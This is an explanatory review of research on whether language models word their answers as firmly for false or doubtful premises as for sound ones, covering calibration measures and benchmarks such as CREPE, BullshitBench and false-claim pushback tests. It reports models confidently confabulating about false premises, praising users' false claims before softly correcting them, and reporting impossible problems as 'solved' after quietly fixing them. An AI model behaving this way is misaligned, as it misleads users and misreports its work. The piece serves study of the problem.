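# Whether language models match their tone to the plausibility of a premise

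## What does it mean for tone to match how believable a premise is?

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a large amount of text how to reply to what a person types. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. A premise is anything a question or request asserts or takes for granted. For example, someone who asks why coffee keeps people awake assumes that it does. Premises differ in plausibility, which is how likely they are to be true given the available evidence. The register of a reply, meaning its overall tone and chiefly how sure it sounds, may or may not vary with the plausibility of the premise.

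The invented replies below illustrate both possibilities. They answer three versions of the coffee question that differ only in the effect the asker attributes to coffee.

| Question | Reply in a uniform register | Reply in a varied register |
|---|---|---|
| Why does coffee keep people awake? | Caffeine blocks adenosine, a chemical that builds up in the brain and makes people drowsy. | Caffeine blocks adenosine, a chemical that builds up in the brain and makes people drowsy. |
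| Why does coffee make people live longer? | Its antioxidants protect cells from damage. | It may not. Coffee drinkers do tend to live a little longer, but they might differ from other people in ways that have nothing to do with coffee. |
| Why does coffee make people invisible in photographs? | Its pigments absorb the light that a camera needs. | It doesn't. Coffee has no effect on whether a camera can pick someone up. |

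Each reply in the middle column has an ordinary, competent tone. The problem is visible only when the three replies are compared, because they all sound equally sure. A person who knew nothing about coffee could not tell from the wording which answer was textbook physiology and which was nonsense. In the right-hand column, the first and last replies are equally firm, and only the middle one is uncertain.

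The photograph question contains a false presupposition, which is a false premise that a question assumes without stating. The asker never says that coffee makes people invisible, so a reply that just answers the "why" accepts the idea without saying so.

### The words that show commitment

An epistemic marker is a word or phrase that shows how committed a speaker is to a claim, or where the claim comes from. Linguists have studied such words for half a century. In *Hedges*, Lakoff (1973) used the term "hedges" for "words whose job is to make things fuzzier or less fuzzy". He was concerned with membership in categories, which he took to be a matter of degree. For example, a robin is fully a bird, a penguin less so and a bat hardly at all. His list of hedges included "very" and "strictly speaking", which tighten a claim.

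Later linguists turned from the edges of categories to the speaker's commitment to a claim. Hyland (2005), in *Stance and engagement*, a study of 240 research articles, distinguished hedges from boosters. Writers use hedges, such as "might" or "perhaps", to hold back from full commitment to a claim, and boosters, such as "clearly" or "obviously", to express certainty. Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, drew on this literature to build a typology for experiments on language models, and classified fifty phrases by type.

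| Type of marker | Examples | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Approximator | somewhat, kind of, about | Loosens the content of the claim |
| Plausibility shield | I think, maybe, it could be | Lowers the speaker's commitment |
| Booster | undoubtedly, I'm certain | Asserts certainty |
| Factive verb | know, realize, understand | Takes the truth of what follows for granted |
| Evidential marker | I heard, Wikipedia says, according to the latest research | Points to a source, and may raise or lower commitment |

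Linguists disagree about whether plausibility shields are hedges in the strict sense. Language model researchers generally treat them as hedges, and often give "I think" as an example.

A speaker who uses a booster, as in "I'm certain that Madrid is the capital of France", asserts the false claim, and a listener can reject it outright. The factive verb in "He realizes that Madrid is the capital of France", an example from Zhou and colleagues, presupposes the false claim, so the sentence asserts only that he is aware of it. A "why" question presupposes its premise in much the same way. Evidential markers can weaken or strengthen a claim; Zhou and colleagues coded "Wikipedia says" as weakening and "Wikipedia confirms" as strengthening.

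Human writers adjust these markers to how settled a matter is. Hyland (2005), in *Prudence, Precision, and Politeness*, reported that hedges were almost three times as common in research articles as in university textbooks from the same three disciplines. Textbooks mostly present accepted knowledge, while articles make claims that other experts may reject. The rate also varied by field, from 8.2 hedges per 1,000 words in electrical engineering articles to 20.0 in marketing articles.

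Not all of that difference reflects doubt. As Hyland pointed out, a hedge can also show deference to readers who will judge the claim. In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) reviewed research on human conversation and noted that people hedge more when they address someone of higher status. A speaker who has no doubt can still say "You might have misunderstood this paragraph." Boosters, too, can express something other than certainty. On the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, Zhou and colleagues found phrases of certainty such as "I'm sure" more than twice as often in questions as in answers (280 against 104 per million words). People who write "I'm sure it's a simple error" are often admitting that they cannot find it. Language models learn from text of this kind, so a hedge or booster in a model's reply does not necessarily reflect the model's confidence.

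### The premise, the model, the wording and the reader

A model's answer to a question involves four quantities. Plausibility is a property of the premise and depends on the evidence, not on the model. Intrinsic confidence is how sure the model is internally. Liu and Cohan (2026) estimated it in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* by sampling further replies and checking how many contradicted the first. Linguistic confidence is how sure the wording sounds, on a scale from 0 to 1. Perceived confidence is how sure the model seems to a reader.

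A premise's plausibility, a model's intrinsic confidence and its linguistic confidence can differ in a single reply. Suppose a model is asked ten times why coffee makes people live longer and names antioxidants every time. Its intrinsic confidence in that explanation is high, although the premise is doubtful. If it writes "It's probably the antioxidants," its linguistic confidence is moderate, but the hedge applies only to the explanation. A reader may come away unsure about antioxidants but quite convinced that coffee lengthens life. Conversely, a model can be entirely and rightly sure that the evidence on a question is divided.

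Readers can also take the same hedge to mean a wide range of confidence levels. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) showed native speakers of seven languages answers with hedges of varying strength, and asked for the lowest and highest confidence the AI model appeared to have in each answer. The English speakers' ranges were 23 percentage points wide on average. Japanese speakers read the most certain phrases as less certain than speakers of the other six languages did. Ulmer and colleagues cite studies in which people used or understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. People also took "possible" to mean a higher probability when it described a risk of deafness than when it described an equally common risk of insomnia.

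Anyone who says that a model's tone "fits" therefore has to say what it fits. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue for faithfulness, which is agreement between the confidence a model expresses in words and its intrinsic confidence. A model with high intrinsic confidence that coffee lengthens life is faithful if it sounds confident, but its tone still does not match the plausibility of the premise.

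### Where hedges belong

Tone should be most tentative when the evidence for and against a premise is evenly divided, because that is when the chance of being wrong is highest. Let p be the probability that a premise is true. Someone who must choose should accept the premise when p is above one half and reject it when p is below. The chance of being wrong is then the smaller of p and 1 − p. This is close to zero both for the premise that coffee keeps people awake, where p is nearly 1, and for the photograph premise, where p is nearly 0. It reaches its maximum of one half when p is one half.

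Lakoff noticed a curve of the same shape for "sort of tall". The phrase fits people of medium height best and short people badly, and its fit drops sharply for very tall people.

A clearly false premise therefore calls for a firm denial. "Coffee may not make people invisible in photographs" challenges the premise, but its hedge suggests that the matter is open. Researchers call any part of a response that challenges the user's premise, openly or indirectly, "pushback". The second and third replies in the varied column both push back, but only the second hedges, so a model's rate of pushback and its rate of hedging are separate measurements. Politeness can also make a denial sound uncertain. Between colleagues, "I'm not sure that's quite right" often means a plain no, and a reader who takes it literally will think the premise more credible than the writer does.

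The direction of a claim is separate from the strength of commitment to it. In their 2012 work on how texts present events, Saurí and Pustejovsky distinguished polarity (whether the event happened or not) from degree of certainty. Together they form a scale from certainly true through possibly true, unknown and possibly false to certainly false.

Counting markers measures only how firmly a model takes a position. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses a list of about a dozen hedges, including "might", "perhaps", "probably" and "unclear", and a list of seven boosters, including "clearly" and "certainly". A filter discards a match if a word such as "not" or "never" appears in the three words before it, so "not clearly" does not count as a booster. The method takes little effort and anyone can repeat it. But "coffee certainly makes people invisible" and "coffee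 certainly does not make people invisible" both score one booster and no hedges, because the "not" in the second sentence follows the marker. "It does" and "It doesn't" both score nothing. To find out whether a model's tone suits a premise, researchers have to record which side the model took as well as how firmly it took it.

### Calibration and discrimination

One reply can show whether a model accepted a premise, but judging whether its confidence is warranted takes many replies, because one false claim stated with 70% confidence doesn't show whether 70% was the right level. Researchers convert the model's wording into numbers, or ask it for a number directly, and then compare those numbers with whether the claims were true.

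A speaker is calibrated when their stated confidence matches how often they are right. For example, about 70% of the claims they make with 70% confidence are true. Terranova and colleagues use a common measure of calibration called expected calibration error. To compute it, they group claims by stated confidence, find the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of claims that are true, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

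Discrimination is how well confidence separates true claims from false ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim received a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect separation.

The Brier score depends on both properties. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the claim's truth value (1 if true, 0 if false), so a lower score is better.

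If 50 claims each have a 90% chance of being true and another 50 each have a 10% chance, we would expect 45 of the first group and 5 of the second to be true, or 50 of the 100. Four speakers might describe these claims as follows.

| Stated confidence | Expected calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for every claim | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 90% for every claim | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
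| 90% for the likely claims, 10% for the unlikely | 0 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 60% for the likely claims, 40% for the unlikely | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.18 |

The first speaker gives every claim a probability of 0.5. Half of the claims are true, so the speaker is perfectly calibrated, but the probabilities don't help anyone tell which half. Every comparison between a true and a false claim is a tie, so AUROC is 0.5. Each probability is 0.5 away from the correct value of 0 or 1, so the squared error is 0.25 for every claim.

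For the third speaker, there are 50 × 50 = 2,500 ways to pair a true claim with a false one. The true claim has the higher number in 45 × 45 = 2,025 pairs, the two tie in 450, and the false claim has the higher number in 25. Counting ties as half gives 2,250 out of 2,500, or 0.90, which is the best separation anyone could achieve knowing only the odds. For the Brier score, the 90 claims that turn out as expected contribute 0.01 each and the 10 surprises contribute 0.81 each, for a mean of 0.09.

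The second speaker is uniformly confident, like the model in the coffee table example, and the first is uniformly timid. Hedging everything equally gives no information about any particular answer, as Yona and colleagues illustrate with a model that assigns 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time. The fourth speaker ranks the claims correctly but varies their tone too little. AUROC measures only the ranking, so it doesn't detect this problem, but the other two measures do.

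Real models do much worse than the third speaker. Yona and colleagues reviewed studies in which the AUROC for separating a model's correct answers from its incorrect ones was mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. They also simulated a well-calibrated model that was wrong 25% of the time and had an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its errors to 5% by staying silent when unsure, it had to withhold 52% of its correct answers.

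An AUROC figure means little unless the reader knows what the confidence was meant to separate. Suppose the third speaker states the same judgments in words, affirming the likely claims with 90% confidence and denying the unlikely ones with 90% confidence. The AUROC for separating true premises from false ones is still 0.90. For separating the speaker's right answers from the wrong ones, it drops to 0.50, because all hundred answers carry the same confidence. Ninety of those answers are right, so the speaker is correct to sound equally sure throughout these claims.

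## Do models answer questions with false premises as confidently as sound ones?

Small open models answer questions with false premises as confidently as sound ones, at least on everyday questions and by one common measure of confidence. The closest direct test is in Wagner's *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026), which used CREPE, a collection of real questions from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five. CREPE's annotations mark about a quarter of its questions as containing a false presupposition. Wagner gave 500 of those and 500 sound questions to five models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. Anyone can download and inspect these models, which have between 2 billion and 14 billion parameters and are far smaller than the leading commercial models.

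At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Wagner's basic measure, raw answer confidence, is the average log-probability of the tokens in the answer. If false presuppositions made the models less sure, answers to those questions should have scored lower, but they hardly did. Across the five models, the AUROC for telling these questions from sound ones was 0.49 to 0.58, where 0.5 is chance. Wagner also trained a classifier that combined this measure with the model's uncertainty about the first token of its answer, but it did no better, at 0.50 to 0.58.

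These are token probabilities, so the result doesn't establish that the two sets of answers sounded equally sure to a reader. A model can give a high probability to the word "perhaps", and a bluntly worded answer can consist of tokens that were only slightly more probable than the alternatives.

An AUROC near 0.5 could also come from a model that corrected every false presupposition as firmly as it answered the sound questions. Wagner's data rule this out for two of the five models. With an ordinary prompt, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B explicitly challenged none of 120 false presuppositions, although the detector looked for set phrasings and could have missed a correction made in passing. (An instruction to point out false assumptions made both models challenge many sound questions too.)

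Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, found much the same behavior on CREPE and three other question sets. When the prompt simply asked for an answer, both small open models and Google's larger Gemini 3 Flash rarely rejected a false presupposition. The researchers also read 100 questions from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and judged that about 13% contained a false presupposition. That is half the rate in CREPE, but it still means that people often ask such questions.

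### Signals inside the model

As a model processes a question, each layer turns the text into a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A hidden-state readout is a simple formula that predicts something about the question from that list. A researcher uses questions labeled "sound" or "false presupposition" to set how much weight the formula gives each number, then tests it on new questions. Wagner used the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any of the answer.

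These readouts scored 0.69 to 0.73 at separating the CREPE questions. A simpler version did slightly better, at 0.74 to 0.78. It averages the hidden states for each group of questions, draws a line between the two averages, and scores a new question by its position along that line. So the hidden state carries some information about whether the premise is false, but the confidence of the answer reflects little of it.

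The readout learned from human labels and might be picking up on how people phrase their misconceptions, so it would be too strong to say that the model knows the premise is false. To test how much vocabulary alone could explain, Wagner trained a classifier on each question's word counts, without using a language model. It reached 0.59 on CREPE, which suggests that word choice is slightly informative but not enough to account for the readouts.

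The same control gave a very different result on SelfAware, another dataset Wagner used. SelfAware takes its answerable and unanswerable questions from different sources. Many of the unanswerable ones are philosophical, so their vocabulary is a strong clue that they are unanswerable.

| What the score comes from | AUROC on SelfAware (answerable or not) | AUROC on CREPE (sound or false presupposition) |
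|---|---|---|
| Confidence of the answer, trained classifier | 0.54–0.67 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Asking the model whether it can answer correctly | 0.61–0.88 | 0.54–0.66 |
| Counts of the words in the question | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Hidden-state readout | 0.97–0.99 | 0.69–0.73 |

Word counts reach 0.87 on SelfAware, so the readout's 0.99 is not clear evidence of near-perfect detection. CREPE is the fairer test because both kinds of question come from the same forum and period. SelfAware is still useful for showing what answer confidence measures. Among its answerable questions, a classifier using only answer confidence separated the models' right answers from their wrong ones with scores of 0.64 to 0.84. Confidence fell when the model was likely to get an answer wrong, but it fell little further, if at all, when the question had no answer.

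Wagner asked the models directly whether each CREPE question rested on sound assumptions, but this didn't help much. Four of the models scored 0.64 to 0.67, and the fifth, Qwen2.5-3B, classified nearly every question as sound and scored 0.43. Qwen2.5-7B also leaned heavily towards "sound", with an average score of 0.93 for sound questions and 0.84 for questions with false presuppositions.

Wang and colleagues found the opposite tendency when they had models check each question's presuppositions as separate statements. On a set of questions about cancer, Gemini 3 Flash correctly rejected 93 of 100 false presuppositions but accepted only 38 of 116 true ones. Llama-3-8B rejected 97 of the false ones and accepted 26 of the true ones. The two studies used different models and questions, so they can only be compared loosely. Still, the form of the request seems able to push a model towards approving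 or rejecting nearly everything, and either way the model doesn't separate true premises from false ones very well. Gemini did better on simple facts from a database, where it rejected 277 of 300 false presuppositions and accepted 222 of 300 true ones.

### Questions about things that don't exist

Answer confidence did respond to one kind of false premise. Wagner asked Gemma 2 2B, the smallest of the five models, the same ordinary factual questions about invented countries and well-known real ones. Answer confidence separated the two groups at 0.90, which Wagner attributes to the model being less confident about names it recognizes as fictional. The false presuppositions in CREPE, by contrast, concern familiar things, and nothing in the question looks out of place.

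The control covers one model, and other work suggests that its result doesn't generalize to every invented name. For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) built 62,411 terms and names by recombining pieces of real ones. Examples include "levamisole dermatitis" and "Octave of Florian", a supposed holiday. They discarded any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. They asked six open models about the rest and counted every reply as a hallucination unless the model declined to answer.

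The models hallucinated more often when the question presupposed that an invented concept meant something. The rate was 33.4% when they were asked what the concept meant, compared with 16.2% when they were asked whether it existed. Rates also varied widely between models, from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B. A low rate does not necessarily show good judgment, because the models that most often declined to discuss invented concepts also tended to decline more often when the concept was real.

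In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) found a similar spread when they audited the language model that Apple builds into its devices. They tested the version available to app developers, which has about 3 billion parameters. The audit included 110 questions with a false premise, such as a request for a property of something that doesn't exist, and 150 answerable questions as controls. The researchers counted a reply as a confident confabulation if it gave an answer and the model rated its own confidence at 80 or more out of 100.

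| Model | Confident confabulation on 110 false-premise questions |
|---|---|
| Apple's on-device model | 69.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 26.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.7% |
| Ministral-3B | 7.3% |

Apple's model declined to answer only 0.7% of the control questions, so it wasn't cautious in general. Pandey and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the comparison with the other three models. They ran Apple's model on a laptop, in a mode that forces each reply into a fixed structure, and reached the others through an online service. A fixed structure may leave less room to object to the question. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap of more than 40 percentage points, but nobody has measured how much of it this explains.

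This audit also looked at wording, which Wagner didn't. The researchers took 3,019 short answers that Apple's model had given with high confidence and recorded 15 features that a user could see, including length, hedging, specific details and stated confidence. A classifier using all 15 separated correct answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.55, so a user would have had almost no chance of spotting the errors from their tone. But only about one in twenty of the wrong answers came from false-premise questions, and the sample excluded answers that the model had marked as less certain. The audit is therefore good evidence that this model's confident wrong answers sound like its confident correct ones, but weaker evidence about false premises.

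### Nonsense in technical language

Invented names are unfamiliar, but the questions in BullshitBench, a benchmark by Peter Gostev, combine real technical terms in ways that make no sense. One legal question depends on the "fiduciary intensity" of a board resolution, a quantity that doesn't exist. The project's page, *BullshitBench v2*, by petergpt (Gostev's account on the code-sharing site GitHub), lists 100 such questions: 40 about software and 15 each about finance, law, medicine and physics. They use 13 techniques, including citing a plausible framework that nobody has proposed and applying a real mechanism where it can't work.

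Three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) each grade every reply. A reply gets 2 points if it clearly rejects the premise (clear pushback), 1 if it notes a problem but still works within the premise (partial challenge), and 0 if it treats the question as valid (accepted nonsense). The final score is the average of the three grades.

Arena, which runs public rankings of AI models, has published results for 88 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting. The page is undated, but the project listed 156 configurations by 7 May 2026, so these results must be older.

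| Developer | Model | Clear pushback |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.5 | 78% |
| xAI | Grok 4.20 (multi-agent beta) | 67% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 48% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 48% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3.2 | 13% |
| Baidu | ERNIE 4.5 | 4% |
| Mistral | Mistral Large | 2% |

Progress varied by company. Anthropic's models rose from 43% with Claude Opus 4.1 to 91% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI's rose from 12% with GPT-4o to 48%, while Google's rose from 15% to 48% and then fell to 37% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Larger models tended to do better, but DeepSeek V3.2, with 685 billion parameters, scored far below Qwen 3.5, which has 397 billion. In the latest result on the project's page, from 7 May 2026, the chat version of GPT-5.5 clearly rejected 34 of the 100 premises, partly challenged 39 and accepted 27. On the project's first set of 55 general questions,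 it clearly rejected only 8.

Ashita Orbis makes the main objection to these scores in *BullshitBench v2*, a self-published critique of an early version of the data. The grading instructions assign 0 to a reply that treats the nonsense as a metaphor and then answers helpfully. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, wrote that "fiduciary intensity" is not a standard legal term, then offered a definition and built a scoring scheme on it. All three judges gave it 0, the same score as a model that noticed nothing wrong. Ashita Orbis argues that the benchmark therefore conflates whether a model detects nonsense with whether it refuses to engage with it.

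The objection is fair, but it changes the ranking very little. A search for phrases such as "not a real concept" found them in only 194 of the 3,242 replies that scored 0, or 6%. Rescoring those replies as partial challenges would raise Anthropic's average from 1.352 to 1.364 out of 2, OpenAI's from 0.769 to 0.782 and DeepSeek's from 0.428 to 0.483. Another 19% of the zero-scoring replies contained words like "metaphor" or "analogy", but those words were about twice as common in replies that scored 0 as in replies with clear pushback, so they are poor evidence that a model had detected a false premise. In any case, someone who asks about fiduciary intensity and receives a scoring scheme will probably believe that fiduciary intensity is real, so the reply deserves a low grade for how well its tone fits the premise.

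The critique's figures suggest that the Claude judge did not favor Claude models, which score highest on the test. It graded Anthropic's models slightly more harshly than the other two judges did. GPT-5.2 favored OpenAI's models, giving them 0.26 points more than the other judges did.

A more serious limitation is that the benchmark has no sound questions, so a model that rejected every question would score 100%. This concern is plausible because Wang and colleagues found that methods that make models better at rejecting false presuppositions usually make them worse at accepting true ones.

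### Does longer reasoning help?

Many models can write out a chain of reasoning before they reply. On BullshitBench, this had a mixed effect on how well they noticed bad premises. Ashita Orbis compared 25 models at different reasoning settings and found that more reasoning raised the scores of 8, lowered the scores of 11 and made no clear difference to the other 6. On average, Anthropic's models gained 0.04 points, OpenAI's lost 0.09 and those of the Chinese company Moonshot lost 0.27.

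Arena suggests that training in reasoning teaches models to solve whatever problem they receive, so they put extra effort into building an answer instead of questioning the premise. The critique attributes the results to the grading, because the judges mark a reply down when the answer overshadows the objection, and reasoning made replies longer for other developers' models and shorter for Claude. However, the correlation between the change in length and the change in score was only −0.38, and one of the critique's own examples fits Arena's explanation better because the model's position changed as well as the length of its reply. Without reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro's reply to a legal question began by stating that there was "zero attributable elasticity". With reasoning, its reply called the same question "magnificent" and answered it.

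Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, tested reasoning on a much larger scale, with about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge. Each claim was true, false or mixed, and the researchers turned it into five requests that took it for granted to an increasing degree. With an invented claim, the five might look like this:

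- Does cold weather cause colds?
- I think cold weather causes colds. Is that right?
- What studies show that cold weather causes colds?
- Write an article about how cold weather causes colds.
- I need a report proving that cold weather causes colds, with citations.

Another language model classified each reply as agreeing with the claim, disagreeing with it or neutral. The correct response was to agree with true claims, disagree with false ones and stay neutral on mixed ones. The table gives the averages over all five kinds of request. For GPT-OSS 20B and GPT-5 Mini, "more reasoning" is the medium setting. For GPT-5 Mini, "less reasoning" is the minimal setting, because the researchers didn't turn its reasoning off completely.

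| Model | Disagreed with false claims: less reasoning → more | Neutral on mixed claims: less reasoning → more |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 45% → 58% | 26% → 8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 55% → 67% | 7% → 9% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 60% → 66% | 5% → 7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 63% → 68% | 22% → 18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72% → 73% | 19% → 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% → 74% | 4% → 4% |

Reasoning helped every model challenge false claims, but the models still left 26% to 42% of those claims unchallenged. They failed more often as the presupposition grew stronger, leaving 37% to 70% unchallenged at the strongest level. Some of these failures may have little to do with belief. When a person demands a report in favor of a claim, a model may write a one-sided text as it would write a debate speech. Two of the five kinds of request made demands like this, so the averages probably overstate how often the models would accept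 a false premise in an ordinary question.

The results for mixed claims, which call for the most tentative replies, are more troubling. With more reasoning, the models stayed neutral on at most 18% of them. "Neutral" means that a reply took no side, so this figure doesn't measure hedging. But Sathyanathan and colleagues judged from their own reading that the reasoning models' replies seemed more confident and persuasive, whether the claim was true or false.

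They then read 240 cases in which two of the models had supported a false claim. In 57% of them, the model had expressed uncertainty somewhere in its reasoning. It then usually made a small factual error while assembling evidence and built on that error until it reached a confident conclusion. As with Wagner's hidden states, there was a sign of doubt before the answer that didn't appear in the answer itself.

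The researchers tested these models in December 2025, and all six are now old.

### The newest models

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved*, tested 14 models, including several recent ones, at the end of September 2026. Unlike BullshitBench, their test includes sound questions. They wrote 30 pairs of mechanics problems. One problem in each pair was valid, and the other was identical except for a single value or assumption that made it physically impossible, such as a load too heavy for the beam to bear. The models had to end each reply with the status "solved" or "cannot solve", and the prompt gave no warning that a problem might be flawed.

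Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol rejected all 30 of the impossible problems. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rejected 28. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected only 7, Claude Sonnet 5 only 3 and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 2. Nearly all the models accepted the valid problems, so the high scores don't come from rejecting everything. The exception was OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, which rejected more valid problems than impossible ones, each time on the grounds that the calculation was too hard to do by hand.

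Replies that accepted a false premise sometimes sounded very sure of it. In one problem, a beam rests on a bed that can push up but can't pull down. The loads must lift the beam's left end by about 3.5 millimeters, yet the problem says that a gauge there showed downward movement, which makes the problem impossible. Sonnet 5 wrote that the reading "directly confirms" that the end stayed in contact with the bed, and Haiku 4.5 wrote that the end "clearly remains in contact".

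Some newer models failed differently. Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 together missed 12 impossible problems. In all 12 replies the model pointed out the flaw, but in 11 it then solved a corrected version and reported the original as "solved". An engineer who read the whole reply would learn that the premise was wrong, but a program that read only the status would miss it.

These scores also vary between runs and reply formats. Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the 30 impossible problems in three runs, but only 12 in a fourth run about a day later. When Yang and Wang replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason, Opus 5 rejected all 30. So did Opus 4.8, which had rejected only 9 under the original format in the same round of tests. Whether a model challenges a false premise therefore depends at least partly on whether the reply format offers an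 easy way to object.

A model that rejects one kind of false premise may accept another. Claude models led BullshitBench by a wide margin in early 2026, yet the later Sonnet 5 accepted almost every impossible mechanics problem. Yang and Wang had chosen the problem types partly because Sonnet 5 struggled with them, so its score is probably worse than it would be on a neutral selection. GPT-5.5 shows the reverse pattern, although the two tests used different versions of it. It rejected 28 of the 30 impossible problems, but its chat version clearly rejected only 34 of the 100 nonsense questions. A model that does the calculation for an impossible load finds the contradiction, but a question about fiduciary intensity requires no step that would expose one.

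On this evidence, the best models of autumn 2026 mostly challenge a premise when their own working contradicts it, and Anthropic's models have mostly challenged technical nonsense since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Small open models still accept the misconceptions in everyday questions, and Apple's on-device model accepts most false premises of every kind researchers have tried on it. How the leading models handle everyday misconceptions is less clear. Wagner tested no model above 14 billion parameters, and the most capable model Wang and colleagues tested on CREPE was Gemini 3 Flash, which rarely objected unless the prompt told it to look for a problem.

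## How firmly do models speak about false, contested and settled claims?

Models object to most false statements, but they often word the objection softly or put praise before it. The most detailed evidence comes from *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026). *Pushback in a Haystack* labeled individual phrases to show how a model objected as well as whether it did, while earlier studies mostly gave each reply a single label, such as "pushed back" or "accepted".

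The statements came from MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions available in many languages. Each question has one right answer and three wrong ones, so inserting each option in turn gives one true statement and three false ones, such as "Sunspots increase every one hundred years." (The real cycle lasts about eleven years.) With 179 questions in each of five languages (English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba), there were 2,685 false statements and 895 true ones. The seven models were Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and five open models.

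The researchers put the statements into three kinds of request:

- Someone asks whether the statement is true.
- A student preparing for an exam asks for search terms or resources related to the statement.
- A professor asks for academic papers related to the statement.

The student and the professor state the false premise openly but don't ask the model to check it. They often name a source, such as a textbook, a friend or the professor's own research. The researchers looked for four types of phrase in the replies.

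| Phrase type | What it does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit refutation | Calls the statement wrong | "is false", "there is an error" |
| Indirect pushback | Softens the objection, or offers an alternative without calling the statement wrong | "is increasingly viewed as an oversimplification", "is rather improbable" |
| Praise | Compliments the statement | "excellent and insightful" |
| Confirmation | Treats the statement as true, at least in part | "validates your finding" |

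Across all models and languages, 65.3% of the replies to students and professors contained some pushback. Typically, fewer than half of those replies called the statement wrong outright, and in Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba, most objected only indirectly. That fits a common view that speakers of these languages communicate less directly than speakers of English or German. But local manners don't fully explain the replies. Five of the seven models praised the user most in Hindi, although research on conversation describes praise as more restrained in South Asia than in the United States.

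Of all the replies to students and professors, 29.4% combined pushback with praise or confirmation. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figure was 60.1%. Most models tended to put the affirmation first, so a student who read only the opening of such a reply might think a false claim was insightful.

Ignorance doesn't fully explain the soft wording, because the models refuted the same statements more readily when someone asked whether they were true. They also pushed back less when the user attributed a statement to a textbook than to a friend. Krastev, Sweatman and colleagues (2025) had already reported in *Epistemic Fragility in Large Language Models* that a prompt's framing systematically changes how models correct misinformation. A model that can recognize a claim as false has better evidence than the user's word about its source, although some deference to a textbook is reasonable for a reader who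 can't judge the claim any other way.

The researchers counted only phrases that comment on the user's statement, not facts that contradict it. A reply that recommended searching for "the eleven-year solar cycle" but said nothing else about the claim would be counted as having no pushback, so the remaining 34.7% of replies did not all accept the falsehood. Indirect pushback is also a broader category than hedging, because it includes firm phrases such as "the accurate answer is actually" and "contrary to". The results show that models often avoid calling a user wrong, but they do not measure how often models sound unsure.

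Indirect pushback is also the hardest category to label consistently. Gemini 3.5 Flash labeled the lines, and two native speakers of each language checked a sample of 200. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, Gemini's agreement with individual speakers was 0.75 to 0.86 for explicit refutation but 0.55 to 0.69 for indirect pushback.

### What readers took from the corrections

To test whether people also noticed, the researchers showed real replies to the student's request to 300 people recruited online, 100 each whose first language was English, German or Chinese. To hide the purpose of the study, they asked participants to pick the three best search terms from each reply. Participants rated the accuracy of the student's statement on a five-point scale before and after reading the reply. Every statement was false, and hard enough that at least one model had failed to object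 even when asked directly whether it was true.

Each participant saw five replies of a single kind: explicit refutation, indirect pushback alone, affirmation followed by indirect pushback, or affirmation alone. Among English and German speakers, only explicit refutation reliably lowered the accuracy ratings. Even then, participants did not rate the false statement as inaccurate in most cases.

| Participants' language | Ratings of "somewhat" or "very inaccurate" after indirect pushback | After explicit refutation |
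|---|---|---|
| English | 28.7% | 46.7% |
| German | 28.6% | 43.8% |

These are shares of ratings, not of people, and they include ratings from participants who had doubted the statement from the start.

The Chinese speakers responded differently. Only affirmation followed by indirect pushback significantly changed their ratings. This is weak evidence that Chinese readers need a compliment before a correction, because the Chinese speakers saw different statements from the other two groups and had more education on average. Each condition also had only about 25 people per language, and responses within each condition varied widely.

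The advantage of explicit refutation for English and German speakers may not be due to directness alone. The explicit replies contained several refuting phrases and could also include indirect pushback, while the indirect replies had at most two lines of pushback, so some of the difference could come from the amount of pushback. Length may also matter. Replies to students and professors averaged 46.7 lines, and only two or three of those lines contained pushback. A participant looking for search terms, like a real student, could easily skip them.

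### Telling a model to wait

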